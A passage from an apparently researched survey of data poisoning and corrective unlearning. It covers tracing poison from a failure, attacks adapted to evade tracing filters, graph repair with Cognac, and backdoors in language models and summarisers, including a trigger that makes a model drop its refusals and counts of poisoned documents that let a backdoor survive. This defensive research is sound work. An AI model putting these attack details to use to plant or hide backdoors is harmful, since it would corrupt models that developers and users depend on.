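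Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the altered images make the attack work. This is plausible, because each image has to push the parameters in the right direction, and some may do this better than others. But their comparison is flawed because the flagged set also contained more than 2,800 clean images, while the set of missed poison contained none. Some of those clean images may have helped the attack, for example by resembling the image the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have been a better test.

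Other experiments suggest that some poisoned samples matter more than others. Hammoudeh and Lowd studied another attack that leaves labels correct, with 50 altered images aimed at one test image. Removing 65.1% of these images on average was enough to correct the model's prediction. Shan and colleagues found 94.9% of the poisoned samples with their tracing method when the attack could alter each image only slightly, and 99.4% when it could make larger changes. They think the attack had failed to make the missed samples effective. If so, only a few percent of the samples were ineffective, far fewer than the 80% that Li and colleagues' result implies.

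Because some poisoned images matter more than others, the discovery rate is a poor guide to how much of the damage a developer can undo. Suppose that the 97 images do carry the whole effect of Witches' Brew. Removing only those images would be enough, at a discovery rate of 0.194, while removing the other 403 would achieve nothing, at a rate of 0.806. A random audit with a discovery rate of 0.8 would still miss about 19 of the 97.

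It also weakens the case for a uniform identified set. A uniform sample of 50 would represent the manipulated set accurately, but it would contain only about ten of the important images and 40 that had little to do with the failure. A list traced from a failure favours the samples that caused it, so results that Goel and colleagues obtained with uniform lists at a given discovery rate don't carry over to traced lists of the same size.

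### Unlearning from a list that includes clean samples

The definition of corrective unlearning assumes that every identified sample is bad. A traced list also includes clean samples, sometimes many, and Li and colleagues tested how well five unlearning methods work under this condition.

Retraining and fine-tuning gave the best results, removing the poison with little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning took much less compute and, on Imagenette, preserved accuracy better than retraining. If the list includes a clean image by mistake, both methods lose only one training example.

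Scrub and SSD also removed the poison, but they lost more accuracy because they use the listed images to change the model. Scrub trains the model away from its answers on these images, and if 3,260 of 3,760 are clean, most of those answers are correct. With the longer lists from EK-FAC, activation clustering and spectral signatures, Scrub left models that were no better than an untrained network. With the list from Δ-Influence, Scrub removed the poison in all six cases and lost much less accuracy.

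For SSD, clean images dilute the signal from the trigger. In the earlier example, the patch weight had an importance of 0.08 for poisoned images and 0.0001 for clean ones, which gave a ratio of 89 when 1% of the training data was poisoned. If only 13.3% of the listed images are poisoned, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.133 \times 0.08 + 0.867 \times 0.0001}{0.0009} \approx 12.$$

A threshold of 10 would still select this weight, but only just. Lowering the threshold to be safe would weaken more of the weights the model needs.

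Bad Teacher did not reliably remove the poison at all.

This ranking is almost the reverse of the one for the patch in the 2024 benchmark, where SSD worked with a tenth of the poison and retraining needed nearly all of it. The benchmark's lists were often incomplete but had no false alarms, while the lists that Δ-Influence produced for the two triggers were almost complete but contained many clean images. Retraining works despite false alarms but fails when triggers are missed, whereas SSD is less affected by missed triggers than by false alarms.

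### Starting from a known training poison

A developer who already has some poisoned training samples might start tracing from one of them instead of waiting for a failure. Li and colleagues tried this against the Witches' Brew attack. It worked on CIFAR-100, finding 84.0% of the poisoned samples, but it found only 8.4% on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded every time after retraining.

They explain the failure by the difference between how one poisoned sample affects another and how the whole group affects the attacked test image. Witches' Brew is designed to change the prediction for that one image, so every effective sample is connected to it, but the samples need not influence one another much. If the known sample is a slightly altered picture of a dog labeled "dog", clean pictures of dogs also support that label, so a search for influential samples may mostly find those.

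The problem is smaller for the patch and the frequency trigger, because the training and test images carry the same pattern. Li and colleagues accept that a training sample can work as a starting point for these attacks, but they advise against relying on it because a developer usually doesn't know which kind of attack has taken place. Identifying some of the poisoned samples therefore doesn't always give the developer a known failure to trace from.

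### Searching for groups instead of single samples

Shan and colleagues also start from one misclassified input, but they test groups of training samples instead of estimating each sample's influence. They group the samples by their effect on the model's parameters, then use a fast unlearning method to remove one group at a time. If the model makes the same error just as confidently without a group, they assume the group didn't cause the error and drop it from the search. They then divide the remaining samples into new groups and repeat the process.

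Removing a poisoned group can change the error much more than removing a clean one. In a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's error, measured against the attacker's label, was 0.09. Removing a clean group lowered it to 0.02, while removing a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. The method needed about three rounds for this attack and about 11 for one that used correct labels, because the correctly labeled poisoned samples were harder to separate from clean ones.

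On CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew, the method found 96.8% of the poisoned images, and 99.7% of the images it flagged were poisoned. These figures are much better than those for Δ-Influence, but they come from different models and attack settings. The five methods that Li and colleagues compared with Δ-Influence include neither this one nor GAS, so their comparison doesn't show that Δ-Influence is the best way to trace poison from one failure. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that both older methods perform worse when the training data is unbalanced. Their own method is for a different setting, where many participants train a model together and the developer wants to know which of them poisoned it.

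All these methods look for the cause of a particular failure. Shan and colleagues explicitly exclude other attacks on the same model. If an attacker used two unrelated triggers with different target labels, tracing a failure caused by one may never find the other. Random mislabelling would be even harder to trace, because each wrong label affects different inputs and the developer would need a separate failure for each.

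### Newer methods and other kinds of data

Much of the recent work applies tracing to language models. Li and colleagues mention two 2025 papers that use influence functions, one by Coalson and colleagues on making language models less toxic and one by Min and colleagues on human feedback. But Li and colleagues note that such methods typically assume a larger identified set than one misclassified input.

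*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a single bad output and traces it back to the training data. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, 5% of which they had poisoned by adding a trigger to the instruction and changing the sentiment of the response. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. A method that combined gradients with the model's internal representations ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones almost perfectly. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies tracing to code-completion models to find the training files behind a malicious suggestion.

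A trigger can also appear in harmless training examples. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests this case by adding examples that contain the trigger but have the correct answer. A good tracing method should not flag them, since they teach the model that the trigger doesn't always change the answer. A method that only searches for the trigger would flag them all.

*SAGE* (2026) is closer to the setting of corrective unlearning because it starts from training examples that someone has checked. It compares each unchecked example with the verified poisoned and clean ones in the model's feature space, the internal representation in which similar inputs lie close together. The method therefore depends on the verified poison being representative of the rest, which Goel and colleagues also assume.

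### Attackers who know about the search

An attacker who expects a search can try to make the poisoned samples harder to trace. If the tracing method measures influence, this conflicts with the attacker's goal, because the attack only works if those samples influence the target.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this by designing poisoned images that both caused the misclassification and had low GAS values. Their method's score for ranking poisoned images above clean ones fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The test could have been harder, but the extra computation needed so much memory that they used 40 poisoned images instead of 50 and a less thorough search. These changes alone reduced the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. They also say their method may fail even without such an attacker, for example when there are very few poisoned samples, or when poisoned samples make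 up 10% of the data and no longer stand out.

Shan and colleagues found a similar conflict. When they moved the poisoned samples closer to clean ones in a face-recognition experiment, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the search still found 96.7% of the poison. Moving the samples even closer stopped the attack from working. Adding harmless samples to blur the boundary between the groups also weakened the attack much more than it weakened the search.

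*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for a filter that checks whether paired images and texts have similar neighbours in different feature spaces. The filter found 100% of the poison from one attack, but only 12.67% after the researchers adapted the attack to it. Without the filter, the adapted attack succeeded more often than the original, at 33.88% on average compared with 26.46%. Resemblance to clean data seems easier to fake than a lack of influence on the target, because a poisoned sample can look ordinary and still change the model. *SAGE* also relies on resemblance and leaves tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

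An attacker can also make the poison vary in influence, so that a method looking for the most influential samples finds only some of it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which concerns models that summarise text, includes such an attack, with equal shares of high-, medium- and low-influence samples. Li and colleagues did not test Δ-Influence against an attacker who knew about the method.

An attacker can also use the search to harm the developer. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that someone could plant samples that cause the method to delete large amounts of clean data, and they suggest requiring a person to investigate when deletions exceed a set limit. Shan and colleagues describe a "false flag" attack, in which a carefully designed input causes the search to trace the attack to an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before the developer takes any lasting action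 against a supplier.

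## Repair in graph networks and language models

In an image dataset, a poisoned sample affects predictions for other images only through the model's parameters. In graph data, it can also affect predictions for other items through the connections between them, which the model uses whenever it makes a prediction. Language models raise a problem of scale, since their training sets are far larger but an attacker needs hardly any more poison.

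### How a manipulated node affects its neighbours

In a citation network, each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. A node's features might record which words the paper contains, and its label is the paper's field. Developers train a graph neural network on papers whose field they know and use it to predict the fields of the others.

Each layer of the network recomputes a node's representation, the list of numbers that describes it inside the model, from the representations of its neighbours. This step is called message passing. In a simple version, the layer takes an average:

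$$h_v^{(l)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)}\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u^{(l-1)}\right),$$

where $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the layer learns, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The features serve as $h_v^{(0)}$. After one layer, a paper's representation depends on the papers it is connected to, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. A manipulated node can therefore send its effect only as many steps as the network has layers, but in a well-connected graph two or three steps can reach many nodes.

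Averaging works because connected nodes usually have the same label, a property called homophily. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that breaks this pattern by adding false edges between two classes. Suppose a feature is 1 for database papers and 0 for machine-learning papers. A database paper with four neighbours in its own field has an average of 1. If the attacker also connects it to four machine-learning papers, the average falls to 0.5. The average for a machine-learning paper attacked in the same way rises from 0 to 0.5, so the layer's output no longer distinguishes the two papers.

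Deleting the false edges restores the averages to 1 and 0, but the network's weights are still fitted to the mixed averages. An earlier method called UtU only removes the identified edges when the model makes predictions and leaves the weights unchanged. In the tests, it failed to undo the attack even with a complete list of the false edges.

False edges that the developer misses also do harm at prediction time, because they still mix the two classes. Retraining doesn't prevent this, since the new model uses the same graph.

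The other main attack was interclass confusion, which swaps labels between two classes. The messages between nodes remain genuine because they carry features, not labels. But the weights learn to fit the wrong labels, which pulls the representations of the two classes together. Kolipaka and colleagues give a simplified proof that if a share $q$ of each class has swapped labels, and those nodes move to the centre of the other class, the distance between the two centres shrinks to $1-2q$ times its original value. With a quarter of the labels swapped, the distance halves. The proof assumes that the nodes move this far, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't establish its size.

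### How Cognac works

Kolipaka and colleagues presented Cognac, a repair method for graphs, at ICML in 2025. It finds the nodes most affected by the manipulation, moves their representations away from those of the manipulated nodes, and then retrains on the labels while unlearning the identified ones.

To find the affected nodes, the developer starts from the identified manipulated nodes or, for false edges, from the nodes at either end. Cognac inverts their features, changing every 1 to 0 and every 0 to 1, and compares the network's outputs before and after, which requires no training. The nodes whose outputs change most depend most on the manipulated ones. Kolipaka's thesis defence recommends using only the 2% to 10% of nodes with the largest changes, which worked as well as using the whole neighbourhood and took much less computation. Some of the selected nodes may be manipulated ones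 that the developer missed.

The next step changes the representations of these nodes. Write $z_v$ for the representation of an affected node, $z_n$ for that of an identified manipulated node, and $z_p$ for that of a neighbour of the affected node that is not on the list. Cognac minimises

$$-\log \sigma(z_v^{\top} z_p) \;-\; \log \sigma(-z_v^{\top} z_n),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A large product $z_v^{\top} z_n$ means that the affected node and the manipulated node have similar representations. If the product is 2, the second term is about 2.13. As training pushes the product down to −2, the term falls to 0.13 and the strength of the push drops from 0.88 to 0.12, so the two nodes don't keep moving apart at full speed.

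The first term pulls the affected node towards its other neighbours, which gives Cognac a target that Scrub lacks on images. In a graph with strong homophily, most of a node's neighbours belong to its own class, so they indicate roughly where its representation should be. Some of these neighbours may be unidentified manipulated nodes, but they are usually a minority.

Cognac then addresses the labels by alternating gradient ascent on the identified nodes with ordinary training on the remaining nodes. The ordinary training preserves the rest of the model's knowledge but could also reinforce any undiscovered manipulation. Kolipaka and colleagues expect the ascent steps to offset this as long as manipulated nodes are a small part of the data. They found that the balance between the two kinds of step matters, and they give each its own optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into parameter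 changes) and learning rate, which is usually lower for ascent.

The procedure repeats several times, changing representations and then labels in each round. On a co-authorship network called CS, the poisoned model classified 44.3% of nodes in the two attacked classes correctly. Changing only the representations raised this to 47.2%, and using only the label steps raised it to 67.2%. Using both raised it to 79.3%, although accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 82.3%.

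### Results with 5% of the manipulation identified

The experiments used ten graphs: six citation networks, two co-authorship networks and two networks of products that customers buy together. The graphs had from about 2,100 to 169,000 nodes. The share of training nodes with swapped labels ranged from 1.45% in one citation network to 39% in another.

Kolipaka and colleagues compared Cognac with four methods designed for graphs (GNNDelete, GIF, MEGU and UtU), and with Scrub, fine-tuning and retraining. They also trained an "oracle" on the full graph with every manipulation corrected. The oracle is a stricter standard than retraining without the manipulated nodes, because it is trained on the correct labels for those nodes, which no repair method receives.

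The older graph methods generally failed to repair the attacked classes even when they received every manipulated node or edge. GNNDelete did reasonably well in some settings but often damaged the other classes. Plain fine-tuning and Cognac's label steps alone did better than these specialised methods, sometimes matching retraining.

With only 5% of the manipulation identified, Cognac recovered most of the accuracy lost in the attacked classes and did better than retraining. On Cora, a small citation network with about 220 manipulated training nodes, 5% is 11 nodes. On the largest graph, Cognac beat retraining by more than ten percentage points, while most of the other methods left the model no better than before. But Scrub did about as well as Cognac at 5% discovery in one case, on Cora with a second type of graph network that uses attention to weight neighbours unequally.

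Figures for swapped labels on Cora show how accuracy on the two attacked classes changes with the discovery rate. This accuracy was 42.0% before repair and 73.0% for the oracle. "Removed" means the developer deletes the identified nodes from the graph. "Kept" means the nodes and their edges stay, but the model no longer trains on their labels.

| Method | 25% identified, removed | 25% identified, kept | All identified, removed | All identified, kept |
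|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognac | 67.8% | 64.8% | 69.3% | 77.2% |
| Cognac's label steps only | 58.8% | 61.7% | 54.3% | 63.7% |
| Scrub | 60.7% | 45.7% | 29.0% | 41.1% |
| GNNDelete | 50.2% | 35.2% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| MEGU | 33.4% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 41.2% |

When a quarter of the swapped labels were identified and their nodes removed, Cognac recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost relative to the oracle. Identifying all of them raised this only to 88% and made Scrub much worse. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that deleting many nodes also deletes genuine connections, which changes the averages of the remaining neighbours in ways that did not occur in training. Keeping the nodes in the graph avoids this. The best way to remove a manipulation therefore depends on its type. Deletion suits a false edge, but a mislabelled node still has useful features and genuine edges.

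The team also tested a trigger, a fixed pattern of features added to some nodes along with a false label. On Cora, accuracy on the attacked class was 25.6% before repair, 46.9% after retraining, 64.1% with Scrub and 78.2% with Cognac. On the other two graphs, retraining and Cognac both exceeded 91%. These results aren't broken down by discovery rate. Retraining usually fails against a trigger when some poison remains, so its success on two graphs suggests that the lists of poisoned nodes were complete or nearly so. The evidence for repair from a 5% list therefore comes from the tests with false edges and swapped labels.

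Tuning probably helped Cognac. For every combination of attack, graph, method and discovery rate, the researchers tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best average accuracy on the attacked and unattacked classes in a validation set. Choosing settings this way requires correct labels and knowledge of which classes the attacker targeted. The other unlearning methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison between them is fair, but a developer with only a short list of bad nodes may get worse results. Tuning may also partly explain why Cognac sometimes beat the oracle. In one Cora experiment, Cognac scored 75.5% on the attacked classes, compared with the oracle's 71.1%, but 56.6% on the other classes, compared with the oracle's 60.7%.

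Kolipaka and colleagues report that Cognac is eight times as efficient as retraining. They measured running times with all the manipulated samples identified and limited each method to a quarter of the original training time. The saving applies to a single run with settings already chosen. If each of the 100 trials in the search for settings took an eighth as long as retraining, the whole search would take as long as 12.5 retrainings.

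Cognac also depends on homophily. In a network where connected nodes usually have different labels, such as a dating network, pulling a node towards its neighbours could move it into the wrong class. All the main tests used homophilic graphs, and Kolipaka lists images and other kinds of graph as future work.

### How many poisoned documents a search can miss

For language models, the number of poisoned documents that remain after a search matters more than their share of the data. The evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, in which Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller ones also trained on half or twice that amount.

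Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the backdoor by how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text a model wrote. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

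Experiments on other behaviours showed the same pattern. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

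None of these experiments removed poison from a dataset, so what they mean for repair is an inference. Suppose a developer deletes the documents found by a search and retrains. If the attacker planted $N$ documents and the backdoor fails with $T$ or fewer, the discovery rate has to be at least

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{T}{N}.$$

The experiments with gibberish put the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The table applies these two values to attacks of different sizes.

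| Documents planted | Backdoor should survive at discovery rates up to | Backdoor should fail from a discovery rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.975 | 0.99 |

An attacker can thus raise the required discovery rate by planting more documents. The number that the developer can safely miss stays near 100 regardless of model size, but the amount of text to search grows with the model. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the smallest model's standard training set contains about seven million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. A detector that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would raise about 7,000 false alarms in the smaller set and 155,000 in the larger, although each contains the same 250 poisoned documents.

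The thresholds are rough and apply to one backdoor, and more complex behaviours may need more poison. On CIFAR, 100 missed images were enough to restore the patch backdoor. A developer who edits the existing model instead of retraining starts with the backdoor already in place, so fewer missed documents might be enough to preserve it. However, Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when training continued without poison. They didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

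### A defence for summarisation models

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* covers how to repair text-summarisation models, from finding the poison to checking the repaired model. The attacker changes summaries in a fine-tuning dataset so that they reverse the article's tone, contain abusive language, get one fact wrong or portray a social group unfairly. The attacks have no trigger, so the model makes similar errors on ordinary articles.

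To detect poisoned examples, the defence first estimates each training example's influence on the model's error over 1,000 clean documents and selects the 20% with the largest influence. It then checks these candidates for signs of each attack. For example, one classifier checks for a positive summary of a negative article, and another checks whether the article supports the summary's facts. Any example that fails a check goes on the list.

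The unlearning step is gradient ascent on the listed examples. With $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for a batch of 16 listed article-summary pairs $(D, s)$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \sum_{(D,s)\in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(D, s; \theta_t).$$

The defence takes at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, it scores the model's summaries of 500 clean documents with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. If the score has dropped below 95% of its original value, the defence returns to the previous checkpoint. It never trains on the retained set, so undiscovered poison can't strengthen the bad behaviour during the repair.

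Thota and Nilizadeh tested their defence on nine models and six datasets. With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, it removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.004. Pruning neurons achieved 70.0%, and retraining achieved 100%. After a 14-minute detection step, ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so ascent saved little time except on the larger models, where retraining took several hours.

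The success of retraining is surprising if it excluded only the detected examples, as the paper describes. It may have worked because, as with interclass confusion, correct examples of the same task counteract the remaining poison. If a search finds 800 of 1,000 poisoned summaries in a set of 10,000, the model is retrained on the other 200 along with 9,000 accurate ones. But the paper also calls retraining an upper bound, so this comparison may have used a complete list of the poisoned examples.

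The reported detection rates are hard to interpret. The defence is said to find 84% to 94% of the poison, depending on the model and attack, but the 20% of examples that pass the first stage contain only 71% to 86% of it. The second stage can only remove candidates, so it can't raise that share. If the 84% to 94% refers only to poison that passed the first stage, the defence found about 60% to 80% of the poison overall.

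The paper comes closest to testing missed poison with an attack that mixes examples of high, medium and low influence. The reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but recovery barely changed, from 90.5% to 89.2%. This suggests that unlearning the detected examples also weakens the effect of the missed ones. The evidence is limited because the detected examples were the more influential ones, and because the paper elsewhere reports recovery of 78% to 82% under such attacks. A controlled test would unlearn random samples of the known poison, from a small fraction to all of it, and keep everything else the same.

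### Restoring facts that false documents overwrote

A summary can pass the check for abusive language and still be poor. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test of healing, requiring the repaired model to give the correct answers it gave before the corruption.

The researchers started with Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth. The model answered 65.84% of questions about these facts correctly. The researchers then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts. Some sets of passages also contained correct facts about unrelated subjects, which unexpectedly made the corruption more effective.

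Three unlearning methods used the false passages but no correct versions of them: gradient ascent, NPO (the gentler form of ascent that REM adapts) and the KL method, which pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from the corrupted model's. All three also trained the model on general web text to preserve its other abilities. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Amount of unrelated text (level) | Corrupted model | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
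|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% |
| 1 | 50.71% | 42.17% | 45.16% | 64.92% |
| 3 | 50.36% | 34.85% | 47.52% | 63.95% |
| 5 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% |

NPO restored nearly all the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent made every model worse. The methods differed mostly in how the model answered after it forgot the false answer. At level 4, among the questions the model got wrong because of the corruption, NPO restored the correct answer in 73% of cases and produced a new wrong answer in 20%, compared with 21% and 66% for gradient ascent. Both methods would look successful in a test that only checked whether the false answers were gone.

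Because NPO had no access to the correct facts, the corrupted model must still have contained them in some form. Rezaei and colleagues found that the facts easiest to restore were of kinds the original model recalled well, such as citizenship or native language, while causes of death and awards usually stayed wrong. The set-up may also have made restoration easier, because the corruption and the repair changed the same small set of added parameters, whereas false documents in ordinary training could change the whole network.

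KL and gradient ascent improved when the researchers gave them passages containing only the false facts. At level 4, KL's accuracy rose from 41.95% to 57.67%, while NPO's fell slightly, from 63.41% to 60.48%. So for some methods, a developer may gain a lot by identifying the false sentences within a document as well as the document itself.

No method could undo a more diffuse kind of corruption. For five of the people, the researchers took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with theirs, so that every "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on questions about these people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and the best method raised it only to 32.41%. The passages attached many unrelated claims to each person, so there was no single false answer to unlearn.

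The main experiments gave the methods all the corrupted passages, as did the GPT-2 experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues, so neither tested an incomplete list. A partial list might still help, because the false facts also lowered the model's accuracy on the same kinds of question about people the passages didn't mention. If false birthplaces make the model less accurate about birthplaces in general, unlearning some of them might repair part of the damage from the rest.

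### Subtracting the change from an earlier checkpoint

A later method uses copies of the model that developers save during training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, argue that the final model is a poor place to measure what the bad documents changed, because it has already absorbed them. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, starts from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the documents. The developer fine-tunes this checkpoint on the identified documents alone and records how much each parameter changes. With $\theta_0$ for the checkpoint, $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned copy and $\theta_D$ for the final model, the repaired model is

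$$\theta_{\mathrm{unlearn}} = \theta_D - a\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0),$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and the final model has 0.90 for that weight, a correction with $a = 1$ lowers it to 0.84. The developer can also fine-tune the checkpoint on an equally large sample of good data and add a multiple of that change to protect the model's other abilities.

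The method's stated goal is to match a model trained on everything except the identified documents, so any missed poison would still be in that model's training data. The subtraction might also remove some of the missed poison's effect. If 50 identified documents and 450 missed ones share a trigger, they probably push many of the same weights in the same direction, and a larger value of $a$ could make up for the 450 missing from the list. A larger $a$ would also enlarge any unwanted changes from the 50 documents.

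Choosing a checkpoint is harder when the list of bad documents is incomplete. Rezaei and colleagues report that a checkpoint can still be useful when it is hundreds of billions of training tokens away from the bad documents, although closer ones work better. A developer who knows when the identified documents entered training can choose a checkpoint saved shortly before. But the missed documents may have entered earlier. If so, the checkpoint already contains some of their effect, and the measured change may be too small.
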